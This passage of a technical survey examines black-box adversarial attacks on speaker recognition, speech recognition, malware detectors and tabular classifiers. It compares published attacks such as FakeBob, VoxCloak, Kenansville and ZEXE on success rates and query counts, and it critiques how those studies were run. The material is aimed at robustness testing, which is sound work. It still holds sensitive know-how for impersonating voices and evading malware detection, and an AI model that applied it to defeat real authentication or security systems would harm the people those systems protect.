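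Patches make sense only if neighbouring features are related. The columns of a table of program properties can be in any order, so a block of adjacent columns has no special meaning. A spectrogram does have an order, but Chen and colleagues stress that its time and frequency axes differ fundamentally from the two axes of an image. Each cepstral coefficient describes a pattern across all the mel bands, so there is little reason to expect adjacent coefficients to have similar gradients. A tester with access to the model can measure the correlation between neighbouring gradient entries directly.

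The tester also needs to know at which stage of processing the perturbation budget applies, because the same budget can allow very different changes at different stages. Suppose sound samples range from −1 to 1 and the budget is 0.01. If the budget applies to the raw samples, the signal after pre-emphasis can change by up to 0.0197. If it applies after pre-emphasis, an attacker can add an offset to the raw signal that grows by slightly less at each sample and approaches 0.33. After 100 samples, or about six milliseconds, the offset can be 0.32, or 32 times the stated budget.

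## Testing classifiers of speech and other signals

### Searching the waveform

Speaker recognition systems identify people by their voices. A verification system checks whether a recording comes from one enrolled person, and accepts it if a score passes a threshold. An identification system picks the most likely speaker from a group, and an open-set version can also reject the recording. Many of these systems return their scores, so an attacker can use the scores to guide a search for adversarial recordings, much as with an image classifier.

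*Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called FakeBob, which applies NES gradient estimation directly to the waveform. At each step, the attacker draws 25 random noise patterns, adds each one to the recording and subtracts each one from it, and submits the 50 results. The attacker then estimates the gradient from the scores. FakeBob moves every sample a small step up or down based on the estimate's sign, and clips it to within 0.002 of its original value, on a scale from −1 to 1.

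A three-second recording at 16,000 samples per second has 48,000 values, and each gradient estimate covers only 25 directions in that space. By the earlier formula for the full space, the estimate's cosine with the true gradient is about 0.023.

The attacker also needs to know the threshold, the score at which the system accepts a recording. FakeBob starts from a rejected recording, sets a goal slightly above its score, and alters the recording until its score reaches that goal. It then raises the goal and repeats until the system accepts the recording. On a system with a threshold of 1.45, this gave an estimate of 1.47. The process took 628 seconds, or roughly 1,200 queries at the speed of the main attack, but the attacker can reuse the estimate for other recordings.

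The attack made 99% of recordings pass as a chosen speaker on two kinds of open-source system. The i-vector system summarises each recording as a list of numbers, and the GMM system compares each recording with statistical models of the speakers' voices. The table gives the mean number of queries.

| Task | i-vector system | GMM system |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | 4,200 | 1,950 |
| Identification | 6,200 | 2,000 |
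| Open-set identification | 4,300 | 1,900 |

The number of queries needed depended heavily on the starting point. For open-set identification on the i-vector system, the attack averaged 1,600 queries when the two speakers had the same gender and 7,000 when they didn't. On Talentedsoft, a commercial service, it succeeded in all 100 attempts, with a mean of about 2,500 queries.

Audio researchers usually report the size of a perturbation as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, so a higher number means a quieter perturbation. At 20 decibels the perturbation has 1% of the recording's power, and at 30 decibels it has 0.1%. FakeBob's perturbations averaged about 31 decibels in the verification and open-set tests. Even without an attack, though, the open-source verification systems wrongly accepted between 10% and 11% of strangers' recordings.

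FakeBob did much worse in a later test, reported by Ge, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *More Simplicity for Trainers, More Opportunity for Attackers*. With a limit of 3,000 queries, it succeeded in 3 of 80 attempts against four commercial services. One service didn't return the scores that FakeBob needs. Talentedsoft did, but FakeBob still failed in all 20 attempts there. The query limit alone can't explain this. The original attacks took a mean of 2,500 queries, so at least a sixth of them must have finished within 3,000. The service may have changed since the original test, and the two tests used different recordings. A tester who wants to use FakeBob as a baseline should first reproduce its results on an open-source system.

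### Searching among voices

Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, argue that FakeBob needs so many queries because it searches directly over waveforms. A modern speaker recognition network turns each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for recordings of the same person. Most changes to a waveform have little to do with who is speaking, so a random change rarely moves the embedding far in a useful direction.

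They compared three search spaces using the same optimiser, NES. The first was the waveform. The second was the speaker input of YourTTS, a speech synthesiser that takes a description of a voice and produces speech in that voice. The third was the speaker input of a version of YourTTS they had retrained to match the embeddings of a speaker recognition model of their own. In each case the attacker saw only the target's scores and had no recording of the victim.

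The table gives averages over five target systems, with 100 voices to impersonate and a limit of 50,000 queries. The lenient threshold is set so that a system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Search space | Success, lenient | Mean queries | Success, strict | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 100% | 6,300 | 100% | 13,600 |
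| YourTTS | 97.0% | 4,400 | 72.6% | 11,000 |
| Retrained YourTTS | 100% | 300 | 100% | 800 |

Hwang and colleagues put the average saving at tenfold. Their table suggests a larger one, about 21-fold over the waveform at the lenient threshold and 17-fold at the strict one.

YourTTS, in the middle row, also replaces 48,000 samples with a much shorter list of numbers, but it saved less than a third of the queries at the lenient threshold. At the strict threshold it did worse than searching the waveform. Counting each failure as 50,000 queries raises its mean from 11,000 to about 21,700. This fits the earlier result that a smaller search space helps only if it contains a large share of the gradient. A synthesiser can produce many natural-sounding voices without giving much control over the features the target system uses to tell speakers apart.

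The retraining aimed to give the synthesised voice nearly the same embedding as the voice it was meant to reproduce, and to keep any two voices as similar to each other after synthesis as before. With only the first aim, success at the strict threshold was at least 99% on four targets, but on the fifth it fell to 6%, from 37% with the original YourTTS. Adding the second aim raised success on the fifth target to 100%. Hwang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since a search space can match the attacker's own model too closely to work well on another.

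A second attack needs only 50 queries, all chosen in advance. The attacker submits 50 recordings whose embeddings are nearly perpendicular to one another. If the attacker's own model arranges voices in much the same way as the target, each score is roughly the inner product of a known embedding and the victim's unknown one. The attacker can then estimate the victim's embedding by solving a system of 50 linear equations, and the retrained synthesiser turns that estimate into speech. As with gradient estimation, the attacker learns only the part of the unknown vector that lies in the directions tried.

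At the lenient threshold, this attack succeeded on 76.8% of voices on average, and its best result on any of the five targets was 91.65%. At the strict threshold, the average was 35.1%, and individual results ranged from 17% to 60%.

A control experiment shows how much the synthesiser contributes. Starting from the same estimated embedding, Hwang and colleagues adjusted a waveform until their own model gave it that embedding, then submitted it to the target. This succeeded for only 4.65% of voices on the first target. The highest success rate was 34.36%, on the fifth target, perhaps because that system and their own shared some training data. The adjusted waveform was in effect an adversarial example for the attacker's model, and it mostly failed to transfer. The synthesiser restricts the result to plausible voices, which different models are more likely to treat in the same way.

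These counts are not directly comparable with those for ordinary adversarial examples. FakeBob must keep every sample within 0.002 of a particular recording, whereas impersonation has no source recording or perturbation budget. Even the waveform search in the table started from a random signal and could change it without limit. The result must be accepted by the system but need not sound like any particular person's recording.

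The lack of a source recording also requires a different baseline. An impersonator can submit recordings of many strangers and hope one passes. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, and each attempt is independent, at least one of 50 attempts will succeed about 39% of the time. A tester should therefore compare a 50-query attack with 50 ordinary recordings at the same threshold.

### Gaps between features and hearing

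A feature extractor can also make an attack easier. Hand-designed speech features only approximate human hearing. They keep some details that listeners barely notice and discard others that listeners use. In *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues note that attacks exploiting this mismatch depend less on the particular model, because many models use similar extractors.

Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2019), in *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"*, built a query-based black-box attack on speech recognition systems, usually known as Kenansville. It splits a recording into components, such as the waves of a Fourier transform, removes those below a chosen strength, and rebuilds the sound from the rest. The attacker removes more components if the system still transcribes the recording correctly, and otherwise restores some to reduce the damage to the sound.

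The attacker has to find only one number, the strength below which to remove components. A one-second recording with 16,000 samples has about 8,000 frequencies, so repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs takes 13 queries to narrow it to a single value. The attack used at most 15 queries. Halving works because removing more of the sound generally makes the classifier more likely to make a mistake, so the attacker doesn't need scores or a gradient.

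Many speech features use a logarithm, which helps explain why attacks that remove quiet components can work. Suppose one frequency band has a power of 0.0001 and the loudest has a power of 1. Removing the quiet band cuts the total power by at most 0.01%, but the natural logarithm of that band's power drops from −9.2 to the lowest value the extractor allows, which is −23 if the minimum power is 10⁻¹⁰. The model's input therefore changes substantially even though a listener may hear almost no difference.

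Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues tested the attack on five transcription systems, using recordings of 1,000 common English words. It eventually caused mistakes on at least 85% of the words for every system, with less distortion than an ordinary mobile-phone codec adds. A system trained on telephone audio resisted the attack better than the same company's standard one. In a separate test, they removed half of the components from a single speech sound, which lasted 31 milliseconds on average. Vowels were the most vulnerable, and the researchers suggest that systems may rely too heavily on vowels' regular frequency patterns.

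The Kenansville attack is untargeted, so the attacker can't choose which wrong words the system outputs. It can also cause much more distortion on other systems. In *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran it against an i-vector system that identifies speakers. It reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 8.0%, while FakeBob reduced it to 19.8%. But Kenansville's signal-to-noise ratio was 8.7 decibels and FakeBob's was 31.4, so Kenansville's perturbations had about 185 times as much power. Kenansville saves queries by making changes that are meant to be hard to hear, however large they are, so a tester needs listeners to judge whether it has succeeded.

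An attacker can also use information that the extractor discards. If a system ignores phase, an attacker can change the phases of a recorded command so that it is much harder for a person to understand but the system still recognises it.

### Identifying the extractor

VoxCloak, the attack that Ge and colleagues introduced, spends its queries on finding out which extractor a system uses. It starts from a list of common candidates. For each one, the attacker takes a recording x of one speaker and a recording x_t of the victim, and looks for a small change δ that makes their features similar:

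$$\min_{\delta}\ \|g(x+\delta) - g(x_t)\|_2$$

Here g is the candidate extractor. The attacker can solve this problem without querying the target by following the gradient of g, and then submits the altered recordings to the target system. If recordings made for one candidate succeed more often than the rest, the target probably uses that extractor or a similar one. A genetic algorithm gives the more successful candidates more of the remaining queries.

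After about 300 queries, the attacker can produce any number of adversarial recordings for the same system without querying it again. Against four commercial services, the attack succeeded in 79 of 80 attempts, with an average signal-to-noise ratio of 21.5 decibels. Occam, an attack that uses only the system's decisions, succeeded every time but used 10,000 queries for each recording. VMask, which relies on transfer from a substitute model, succeeded in 18 of 80 attempts.

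Besides the fixed signal processing that comes before a model, the candidates include two speaker embeddings computed by trained neural networks, the d-vector and the x-vector. VoxCloak chose one of these embeddings for three of the four services, which is close to choosing a good substitute model from a list. The services don't publish their designs, so the results show that the chosen candidate was similar enough to fool them, but not that they use it.

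Abdullah, Warren and colleagues found that adversarial recordings made by following gradients almost never transfer between speech systems, even between two copies with the same architecture, training data and random seed. VoxCloak can still succeed because it first tests which candidate's recordings transfer and then uses only that one. Transfer also depends on the perturbation budget. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured it with a budget of 0.05, 25 times FakeBob's usual limit. At that budget, recordings made for one i-vector system fooled all five variants that differed from it in a single setting, but succeeded only 5% of the time on the GMM system.

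### Defences that change the features

If an attack depends on the features, a defender can try to disrupt it by changing them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues proposed feature compression, which groups frames with similar features into clusters and replaces each cluster with its average. Like local averaging in an image, this weakens changes that vary independently from frame to frame but preserves a change that is the same in every frame.

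The table compares feature compression with two defences that alter the waveform. It shows the i-vector system's accuracy on recordings the attacker made to fool the undefended system. PGD is the white-box attack used earlier on images, run here with 100 steps.

| Defence | Unaltered | FakeBob | PGD | Kenansville |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 19.8% | 0% | 8.0% |
| Feature compression | 94.0% | 85.5% | 20.8% | 26.7% |
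| Random noise added to the waveform | 89.2% | 95.4% | 81.2% | 40.6% |
| Rounding the samples | 86.8% | 91.3% | 67.2% | 31.7% |

All three defences look effective against FakeBob, but FakeBob stops as soon as it succeeds. Its recordings therefore lie just across the decision boundary, and almost any disturbance can move them back. Feature compression does much worse against PGD, which continues after it succeeds. Feature compression also does little against Kenansville, perhaps because averaging can't restore sound that the attacker has removed.

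An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the search. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested such attacks, most of the defences they studied became ineffective. Most of the randomised defences still resisted black-box attacks, including feature compression, which is randomised because its clustering starts from randomly chosen frames. But the searches may simply have stalled, as with randomly altered scores on images.

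The white-box results are better evidence. Combining feature compression with adversarial training raised accuracy by 13.62% over adversarial training alone, and the attack required about a hundred times as much effort. Other defences didn't necessarily add anything to adversarial training. A tester should therefore evaluate the whole combination, because results for its parts don't reliably predict how it will perform.

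### Transfer between waveform and spectrogram models

Some sound classifiers take the waveform directly as input, and others take a spectrogram. If adversarial examples transferred well between the two, an attacker could treat the spectrogram as an image, attack it with existing methods, and convert the result back into sound.

Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether attacks transfer between networks that recognise ten genres of music from different representations of the sound. They used two white-box attacks on a spectrogram network, then rebuilt the sound by combining the altered magnitudes with the original phases and gave it to a waveform network. The waveform network's accuracy was 78.29% on sound rebuilt from unaltered spectrograms and 27.91% on sound rebuilt from altered ones. Rebuilding alone did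 not reduce accuracy, which was 77.99% on the original recordings.

In *Enhancing Transferability of Audio Adversarial Example for Both Frequency- and Time-domain* (IJCAI 2025), Tian, Long and colleagues found much weaker transfer on recordings of city sounds. Examples made for a waveform model fooled a spectrogram model 19.0% of the time, and the reverse worked 23.7% of the time. The models' architectures were probably not the reason, since the figures appear to come from two ResNet-18 networks that differed mainly in what they took as input.

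The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the result.

| | Koerich and colleagues | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Spectrogram to waveform | Both |
| What the attack changes | The spectrogram | The waveform |
| Spectrogram | All frequencies | Mel bands |
| Limit on the waveform | None | 0.01 per sample |
| Result for spectrogram to waveform | Accuracy falls from 78.29% to 27.91% | 23.7% of attacks succeed |

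The perturbations in the music study were probably larger than those used by Tian and colleagues. In the attack that reduced accuracy to 27.91%, the average signal-to-noise ratio was 14.6 decibels. For a recording with a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, that means a typical change of 0.019 per sample. Under the limit used by Tian and colleagues, the typical change can't exceed 0.01. The perturbations in the music study were also audible to all four people in a small listening test, most of whom described them as slight background noise.

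The waveform network in the music study may also have been unusually similar to a spectrogram network. Its first layer was a fixed set of filters that separate the sound into frequency bands, so its later layers received much the same information as a spectrogram contains.

Another possibility is that the waveform network was sensitive to noise in general. The two attacks that Koerich and colleagues used give some support for this. The attack with the louder perturbation was less effective on the spectrogram network, reducing accuracy to 16.76%, compared with 9.89% for the other attack. But it was more effective on the waveform network, where accuracy fell to 27.91%, compared with 33.35%. Testing random noise with the same power in each frequency band as the perturbation would show how much of the drop came from the adversarial pattern, but the paper has no such test.

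Tian and colleagues improved transfer by attacking both kinds of model at once, passing the gradients of both back to the waveform and combining them. With equal weights, the waveform model dominated the search, so they adjusted the weights at each step. The examples fooled the two source models 96.6% and 89.8% of the time. On ten other models, success ranged from 6.1% to 68.9%, and the two lowest rates were on adversarially trained models. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of input a system reads can therefore target both kinds at once, but success on the source models is a poor guide to success on others.

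### Stripes on a spectrogram

In *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations* (2026), Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues studied perturbations that multiply each mel band by its own constant, between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, throughout the recording. On a spectrogram with time running from left to right, these changes appear as horizontal stripes, where each stripe is one frequency band made louder or quieter. Different microphones and rooms have similar effects on sound.

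This reduces the search to 64 numbers for one of the tested models and 128 for the other. The three datasets covered everyday sounds, spoken commands and musical instruments. Accuracy fell substantially on all three, even though training had included several kinds of altered recordings. Adversarial training with the same kind of filter helped, but it made training up to ten times as long.

The paper also compares a version of PGD, which follows the model's gradient, with random search over the same filters. PGD did significantly better in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The exception was one model on musical instruments. The paper doesn't report how many filters the random search tried or whether each attempt built on the previous one, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a query-based attack would do. At ε = 1 the allowed filters include one that silences every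 band, but neither method found it reliably, even though the search space is small.

These filters resemble the stripes that start the Square Attack, rotated by 90 degrees. As with pre-emphasis, a logarithm after the filter turns each band's factor into a constant added to every frame. But many speech systems then subtract each feature's average over the recording, which removes such constants. The i-vector system that Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested includes this step. A filter that fools a classifier of everyday sounds could therefore have almost no effect on such a speech system, even if the model that receives the features were equally fragile.

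### The missing comparison

NES works on waveforms, and gradient attacks developed for images work on spectrograms. None of these audio studies tested the Square Attack, so it is still unknown whether square patches save as many queries on sound as on photographs. The studies also didn't cover time series other than sound, such as heart recordings or vibration measurements.

The existing comparisons each vary something else. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran FakeBob and SirenAttack, which uses a swarm of candidate perturbations instead of a gradient estimate, on the same system with the same perturbation budget of 0.002. The system's accuracy was 19.8% under FakeBob and 18.7% under SirenAttack. The settings allowed FakeBob 10,000 queries per recording and SirenAttack up to 225,000. Both attacks search the whole waveform, so this comparison is between optimisers rather than search spaces. Hwang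 and colleagues compared search spaces with the same optimiser, but without a perturbation budget.

A direct test would run the same random search with several kinds of proposal:

- blocks of neighbouring samples that all change by the same amount
- blocks of samples with independent signs
- short bursts of sound in a narrow frequency band, which appear as rectangles on a spectrogram
- changes to one frequency band throughout the recording

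Every proposal should have the same limit on changes to the waveform and the same number of queries. The tester should run the search on two models trained on the same recordings, one that reads waveforms and one that reads spectrograms. The first kind of proposal, a uniform block of samples, is the closest equivalent of a square patch. Pre-emphasis would remove most of its effect, so the tester should also repeat the comparison with that step switched off. If the blocks then do much better, the extractor caused their failure. If they still do no better than independent signs, neighbouring samples probably don't have similar enough gradients for uniform blocks to help.

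## Testing classifiers of programs, tables and text

The samples of a recording have a fixed order in time, so a tester can at least define a block of neighbouring samples. Programs, tables and text often have no equivalent, because adjacent values in the classifier's input may be unrelated. Many of the values also can't change gradually. For example, an app either requests access to the camera or doesn't. A change can also make the input invalid, for instance by stopping a program from running.

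The usual perturbation budgets also stop working. Suppose every feature is either 0 or 1. Flipping one feature or all of them gives an l-infinity norm of 1, so a budget below 1 forbids every change and a budget of 1 allows any change. The l2 norm is the square root of the number of flips, so the only useful measure is the number of flips itself, called the Hamming distance.

### What a "square" covers in a table

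Suppose a bank decides who gets a loan using a linear model with five columns, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table shows two ways of ordering the columns. Each slope is the change in the approval score when that column rises by 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | Income | Savings | Age | Debt | Missed payments |
| Slope | 3 | 2 | 0 | −3 | −2 |
| Second order | Income | Debt | Savings | Missed payments | Age |
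| Slope | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

A row of a table has only one dimension, so a square patch becomes a run of neighbouring columns. Suppose the attacker changes two neighbouring columns at a time, moving both up or both down by 0.1. With the first order, raising income and savings together adds 0.5 to the score. With the second order, income is next to debt, and their effects cancel. The best patch then lowers missed payments and age, which adds only 0.2. The attack looks less than half as effective, even though the applicants and the model are the same.

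Five columns form ten pairs, but only four of those pairs are adjacent in any given order. An attacker who picks two columns at random and chooses the sign of each change separately doesn't depend on the order. They can raise income and lower debt, which adds 0.6.

On photographs, grouping the changed pixels into a square saves the Square Attack many queries. If a table's columns are in arbitrary order, a block of adjacent columns is a random group, so there is no reason to expect the same saving. A tester can check whether the order matters by shuffling the columns for the attack and restoring their original order before each query. If the results vary no more between column orders than between random seeds, the original order isn't helping the attack.

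### The Square Attack on malware features

*Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense* (Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, 2025) reports one of the few published results for the Square Attack outside images, from a test on a defended detector of Windows malware. The attack succeeded on 24.3% of samples, with a mean of 2,847 queries and a limit of 5,000. The paper concludes that its defense greatly increases the effort needed for attacks without gradients.

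The detector is a fully connected neural network that takes 2,381 numbers about each program as input. These come from EMBER, a public dataset of features such as byte frequencies, header fields and imported functions. The paper doesn't say how the attack applied square patches to this list. The table shows three possibilities, calculated for the attack's usual first patch, which covers 5% of the input.

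| Layout of the 2,381 features | What the first patch covers |
|---|---|
| A 49-by-49 grid with 20 empty cells | 11 separate runs of 11 features, spread over a stretch of 501 |
| One row, with patches that must be square | 1 feature |
| One row, with patches stretched into runs | 119 neighbouring features |

The name "Square Attack" could refer to any of these three different searches. A fully connected network also has no small filters for a compact patch to fill, and it could learn the same function with its inputs in any order.

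The paper gives no perturbation budget for this attack either, and it describes no step that turns the altered features back into a program. Many of the changes probably couldn't be made to a real file. For example, 256 of the features are the shares of a file taken up by each byte value, which must add up to 1, so a patch that raises several of them and lowers none produces values that no file can have. In a separate test, attacks that kept the file valid succeeded 24.9% of the time, but the paper doesn't say whether the Square Attack was one of them. The validity checks it lists cover the file's structure and not what the program does when it runs.

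The reported mean of 2,847 queries must leave out failures. If each failure counted as 5,000 queries, failures alone would bring the mean to at least 3,785. Including them would raise the mean to about 4,480.

It is also unclear how much the defense contributed, because the paper has no result for the Square Attack on the undefended detector. The defense estimates the model's uncertainty from ten random passes, so the same input can get different scores, which alone can stall a random search. An attack adapted to the defense, with access to the model, succeeded on 31.5% of samples, while the standard C&W attack, which ignores the defense, reached 37.2%. An adapted attack should normally do at least as well as a standard one, so this one was probably weak. The 24.3% is therefore no evidence for or against square patches on malware features, and only weak evidence that the detector is robust.

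### Flipping yes-or-no features

A defense that seems to work against one attack can fail against a stronger one. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi tested Android malware detectors that describe each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as permissions and the system functions it calls. Their σ-binary attack is white-box because it follows the model's gradient, but its results show what a good enough query-based search might find.

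The attack first treats the features as continuous. The number of flips has no useful slope, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$\tilde d(\delta) = \sum_{i} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i, and σ is a small constant. With σ = 0.01, a change of 0.01 counts as about 0.01 of a flip, and a change of 1 counts as 0.99. The attack then rounds the features one at a time, starting with those that changed most, and stops as soon as the detector classifies the app as benign. This avoids unnecessary flips.

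The σ-binary attack beat four defenses that use a second model to spot adversarial examples more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten feature flips, and every time with 20. The strongest defense, PAD-SMA, had stayed above 83.45% accuracy against 15 earlier gradient attacks, even with no limit on the number of changes. Those attacks had mostly failed because they handled yes-or-no features badly. Against PAD-SMA, σ-binary succeeded on 36.34% of apps with fewer than ten flips, 89.79% with 50 and 94.56% without a limit.

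There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten features from 10,000, but a black-box attacker may not need the best ten. The linear model that Croce and colleagues used for pixels applies directly to yes-or-no features. In that model, random search needs fewer than about 4,800 queries on average if any ten of the 100 most useful features are enough, and fewer than about 430 if any ten of the best 1,000 are. Real detectors can be harder to attack, because features interact and changing a single feature may leave the score unchanged.

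Mimicry, the only method in the comparison that searches by querying the model, changes malware to look more like benign apps. It was also the only one that didn't always succeed against the undefended network. All these attacks change features directly. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi limit each feature to a permitted range and rely on an approximate mapping back to real apps. The success rates show how fragile the models are, but not how many working malicious apps would get through.

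### Searching over added content

An attacker who changes the program itself can avoid most validity problems by leaving the existing code alone and adding content that doesn't affect what the program does. The attacker then searches over the added content, and the perturbation budget becomes a limit on how much the file may grow.

*A New Formulation for Zeroth-Order Optimization of Adversarial EXEmples in Malware Detection* (Rando, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) compares two such attacks on Windows malware detectors. The older attack, GAMMA, adds pieces taken from legitimate programs and uses a genetic algorithm to choose among them. A penalty discourages large additions, but the attacker can't fix their size in advance. The new attack, ZEXE, adds a fixed amount of random text and then changes its characters.

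ZEXE treats each character's code as a number so it can search in small steps. In each round, it tries five random perpendicular directions, keeps the best result so far and estimates a gradient. If the estimate is close to zero, it starts again from new random text.

Rando and colleagues tested the attacks against two malware detectors, using 200 malicious programs and at most 1,000 queries for each program. One detector, MalConv, is a convolutional network that reads a file's raw bytes. The other applies decision trees to the 2,381 EMBER features. The table also includes blind sampling, which draws new random content for every query, and OZD, which estimates gradients but never restarts.

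| Attack | MalConv: evasion | MalConv: added | Trees: evasion | Trees: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind sampling | 27% | 212 KB | 20% | 476 KB |
| OZD | 55% | 212 KB | 13% | 476 KB |
| GAMMA, best setting | 58% | 882 KB | 20% | 1,514 KB |
| ZEXE | 60% | 212 KB | 37% | 476 KB |

According to the paper's introduction, ZEXE needs half the perturbation size at the same number of queries, but in the measurements it added only about a quarter as much as GAMMA on MalConv and a third as much on the tree model. The gain in evasion is less consistent. Four more programs out of 200 evaded MalConv, which could easily be chance, but 34 more evaded the tree model.

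The two attacks had the same query limits, but successful ZEXE attacks averaged 92 queries against MalConv and 187 against the trees, compared with 14 and 10 for GAMMA. A tester with a limit of 20 queries might reach the opposite conclusion about which attack is better.

On the tree model, GAMMA only matched blind sampling, so content from legitimate programs worked no better than random content a third of the size. OZD did worse than blind sampling. Small steps often leave a decision tree's score unchanged, and restarting helps ZEXE when it gets stuck this way.

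The results on MalConv are harder to explain. OZD averaged about six queries per success, although a single gradient estimate takes ten. Many of its successes must therefore have come from the random starting text or slight variations of it. Blind sampling should have found such text too, but it succeeded half as often. Rando and colleagues limited ZEXE's text to printable characters and don't say whether blind sampling had the same limit, so part of ZEXE's advantage may come from the choice of characters rather than the search.

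ZEXE comes with a proof that it approaches a point where small changes no longer help, but the proof doesn't cover the attack on either detector. It assumes that the loss never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. But ZEXE rounds its numbers down to whole characters, so the loss stays constant and then jumps. Character codes also have no natural distance, since "A" and "B" are neighbours only as numbers.

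### Programs drawn as images

Some detectors turn a program into an image and give it to an ordinary image classifier, which raises the question of whether image attacks can be used against them. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked such a detector in two ways. The detector uses a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and its developers retrain it every month to keep up with new malware.

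The first attack was PGD, which had full access to the model and changed the pixels directly. It succeeded every time, even with an l-infinity budget of 2/255. The second was MalGuise, a black-box attack that reroutes some of the program's function calls through added code without changing what the program does. It succeeded 13% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also ran MalGuise on MalConv, where it succeeded on more than 90% of the same programs, so it isn't a weak attack in general. They suggest that its changes affect only small, scattered parts of the image, and that a network trained on photographs mostly ignores such details. MalGuise also had a small query budget of six rounds of 40 trials, and could enlarge the file by at most 5%.

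The choice of programs probably lowered the success rate as well. To compare nine versions of the detector fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine detected. That left between 54 and 541 programs per test, from monthly collections of about 1,200 to 1,600. These programs are likely to lie far from the decision boundary.

The gap between 100% and 13% could be due to PGD's access to the model, its freedom to make changes that no working program could contain, or both. In images of this kind, each pixel usually represents a byte, so a small change to every pixel would corrupt most of the program's instructions. A white-box attack limited to changes that leave the program working would separate the two causes, but the study doesn't include one.

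Training against one attack did little to stop the other. After adversarial training with PGD on old and new malware, PGD's success rate at 2/255 fell to 3.2%, but MalGuise still succeeded 13.8% of the time. Training on programs altered by MalGuise reduced its success rate to 5.1%, while PGD still succeeded every time. A classifier's robustness to pixel changes therefore doesn't show that it is robust to changes in the program.

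A square patch in the image would also change several separate parts of the file. If each row shows 256 bytes, a 10-by-10 square covers ten runs of ten bytes, each starting 256 bytes after the previous one. Longer rows would give the same bytes different vertical neighbours. Content added at the end of a file fills whole rows at the bottom of the image, so the realisable equivalent of a patch is a horizontal band.

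### Image attacks on tables

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) runs five attacks designed for images on 11 tabular datasets, which shows what happens when an attack treats a table like an image. All five are white-box attacks, so the benchmark provides no direct evidence about query counts.

Tables often have categorical columns, such as marital status. The benchmark replaces each one with a yes-or-no column for every category, and in each row exactly one of these should be 1. The Adult dataset, which describes people's jobs and incomes, has six numerical columns, and its eight categorical ones become 99 yes-or-no columns.

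On two mostly categorical datasets, four of the five attacks on neural networks left almost all the yes-or-no columns unchanged, while the fifth, PGD, changed about half of them. He and colleagues conclude that most of these attacks are biased towards numerical features, and that PGD's projection step helps it handle categorical ones.

Zero gradients are a more likely explanation. FGSM, the simplest attack in the benchmark, moves every column with a nonzero gradient by ε. If the attack then clips values to between 0 and 1, about half of the yes-or-no columns should change, because the rest are already at the limit in the direction of the step. On logistic regression, a linear model, FGSM changed 40% to 52% of them. On neural networks it changed almost none, so the gradients there were probably zero. PGD starts from random noise, so after clipping it would change about half of the columns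 even with zero gradients. If the gradients were zero, this is a form of gradient masking, which would not affect a query-based attack that swaps whole categories.

The altered rows were often implausible. The benchmark allowed FGSM, PGD and BIM to make changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the Adult dataset, a statistical test flagged nearly all of these three attacks' outputs as outliers. It flagged 14% to 34% of the outputs of C&W, which makes smaller changes but succeeded less often. The attacks also had no rules to keep rows valid, so a successful example might contain a fractional value, such as 0.3, for whether someone is married.

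### Enforcing valid combinations

A combination of values in a row can be impossible even if each value is possible on its own. For example, an applicant can't have more open credit accounts than credit accounts in total. Enforcing rules like this can reduce an attack's success rate to zero.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) tested attacks on loan applications and on CTU-13, a dataset of network traffic. Ordinary PGD produced no valid adversarial examples on either. If a rule requires one column to equal the product of two others, an attack that changes all three independently will almost never satisfy it. Adding a solver to fix the rule violations didn't help. C-PGD, a version that includes the rules in its loss, succeeded on 9.85% of the loan applications but on none of the network traffic.

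A search designed around the rules did better. MoEvA2, later written MOEVA, is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's output probabilities. According to *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), it tries to make the model misclassify the row while keeping the row close to the original and breaking as few rules as possible. On random forests, MoEvA2 succeeded on 5.41% to 41.51% of inputs, depending on the dataset. An older attack that ignored the rules found nothing valid on three of the four datasets.

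*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) introduced CAPGD, a gradient attack that satisfies the rules and runs 75 times as fast as MOEVA, although MOEVA still had the highest success rate. The paper's combined attack runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only where CAPGD fails. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses the same combination to test large models pretrained to handle tables in general.

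How a study reports success also matters. *CaFA* (2025) gives the share of altered rows that the model misclassifies, the share that satisfy the rules, and the share that meet both conditions. The third figure can't be calculated from the first two. If the model misclassifies 90% of altered rows and 20% satisfy the rules, the share that meet both conditions could be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

Query-based attacks developed for images can also look very successful on tables. In *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024) adapted the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump to keep fixed columns unchanged and use only permitted values. They attacked four tree-based models on each of three datasets.

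| Dataset | Columns the attacker can change | Boundary Attack: success | Boundary Attack: mean queries | HopSkipJump: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 109 of 115 | 100% | 275–310 | 100% |
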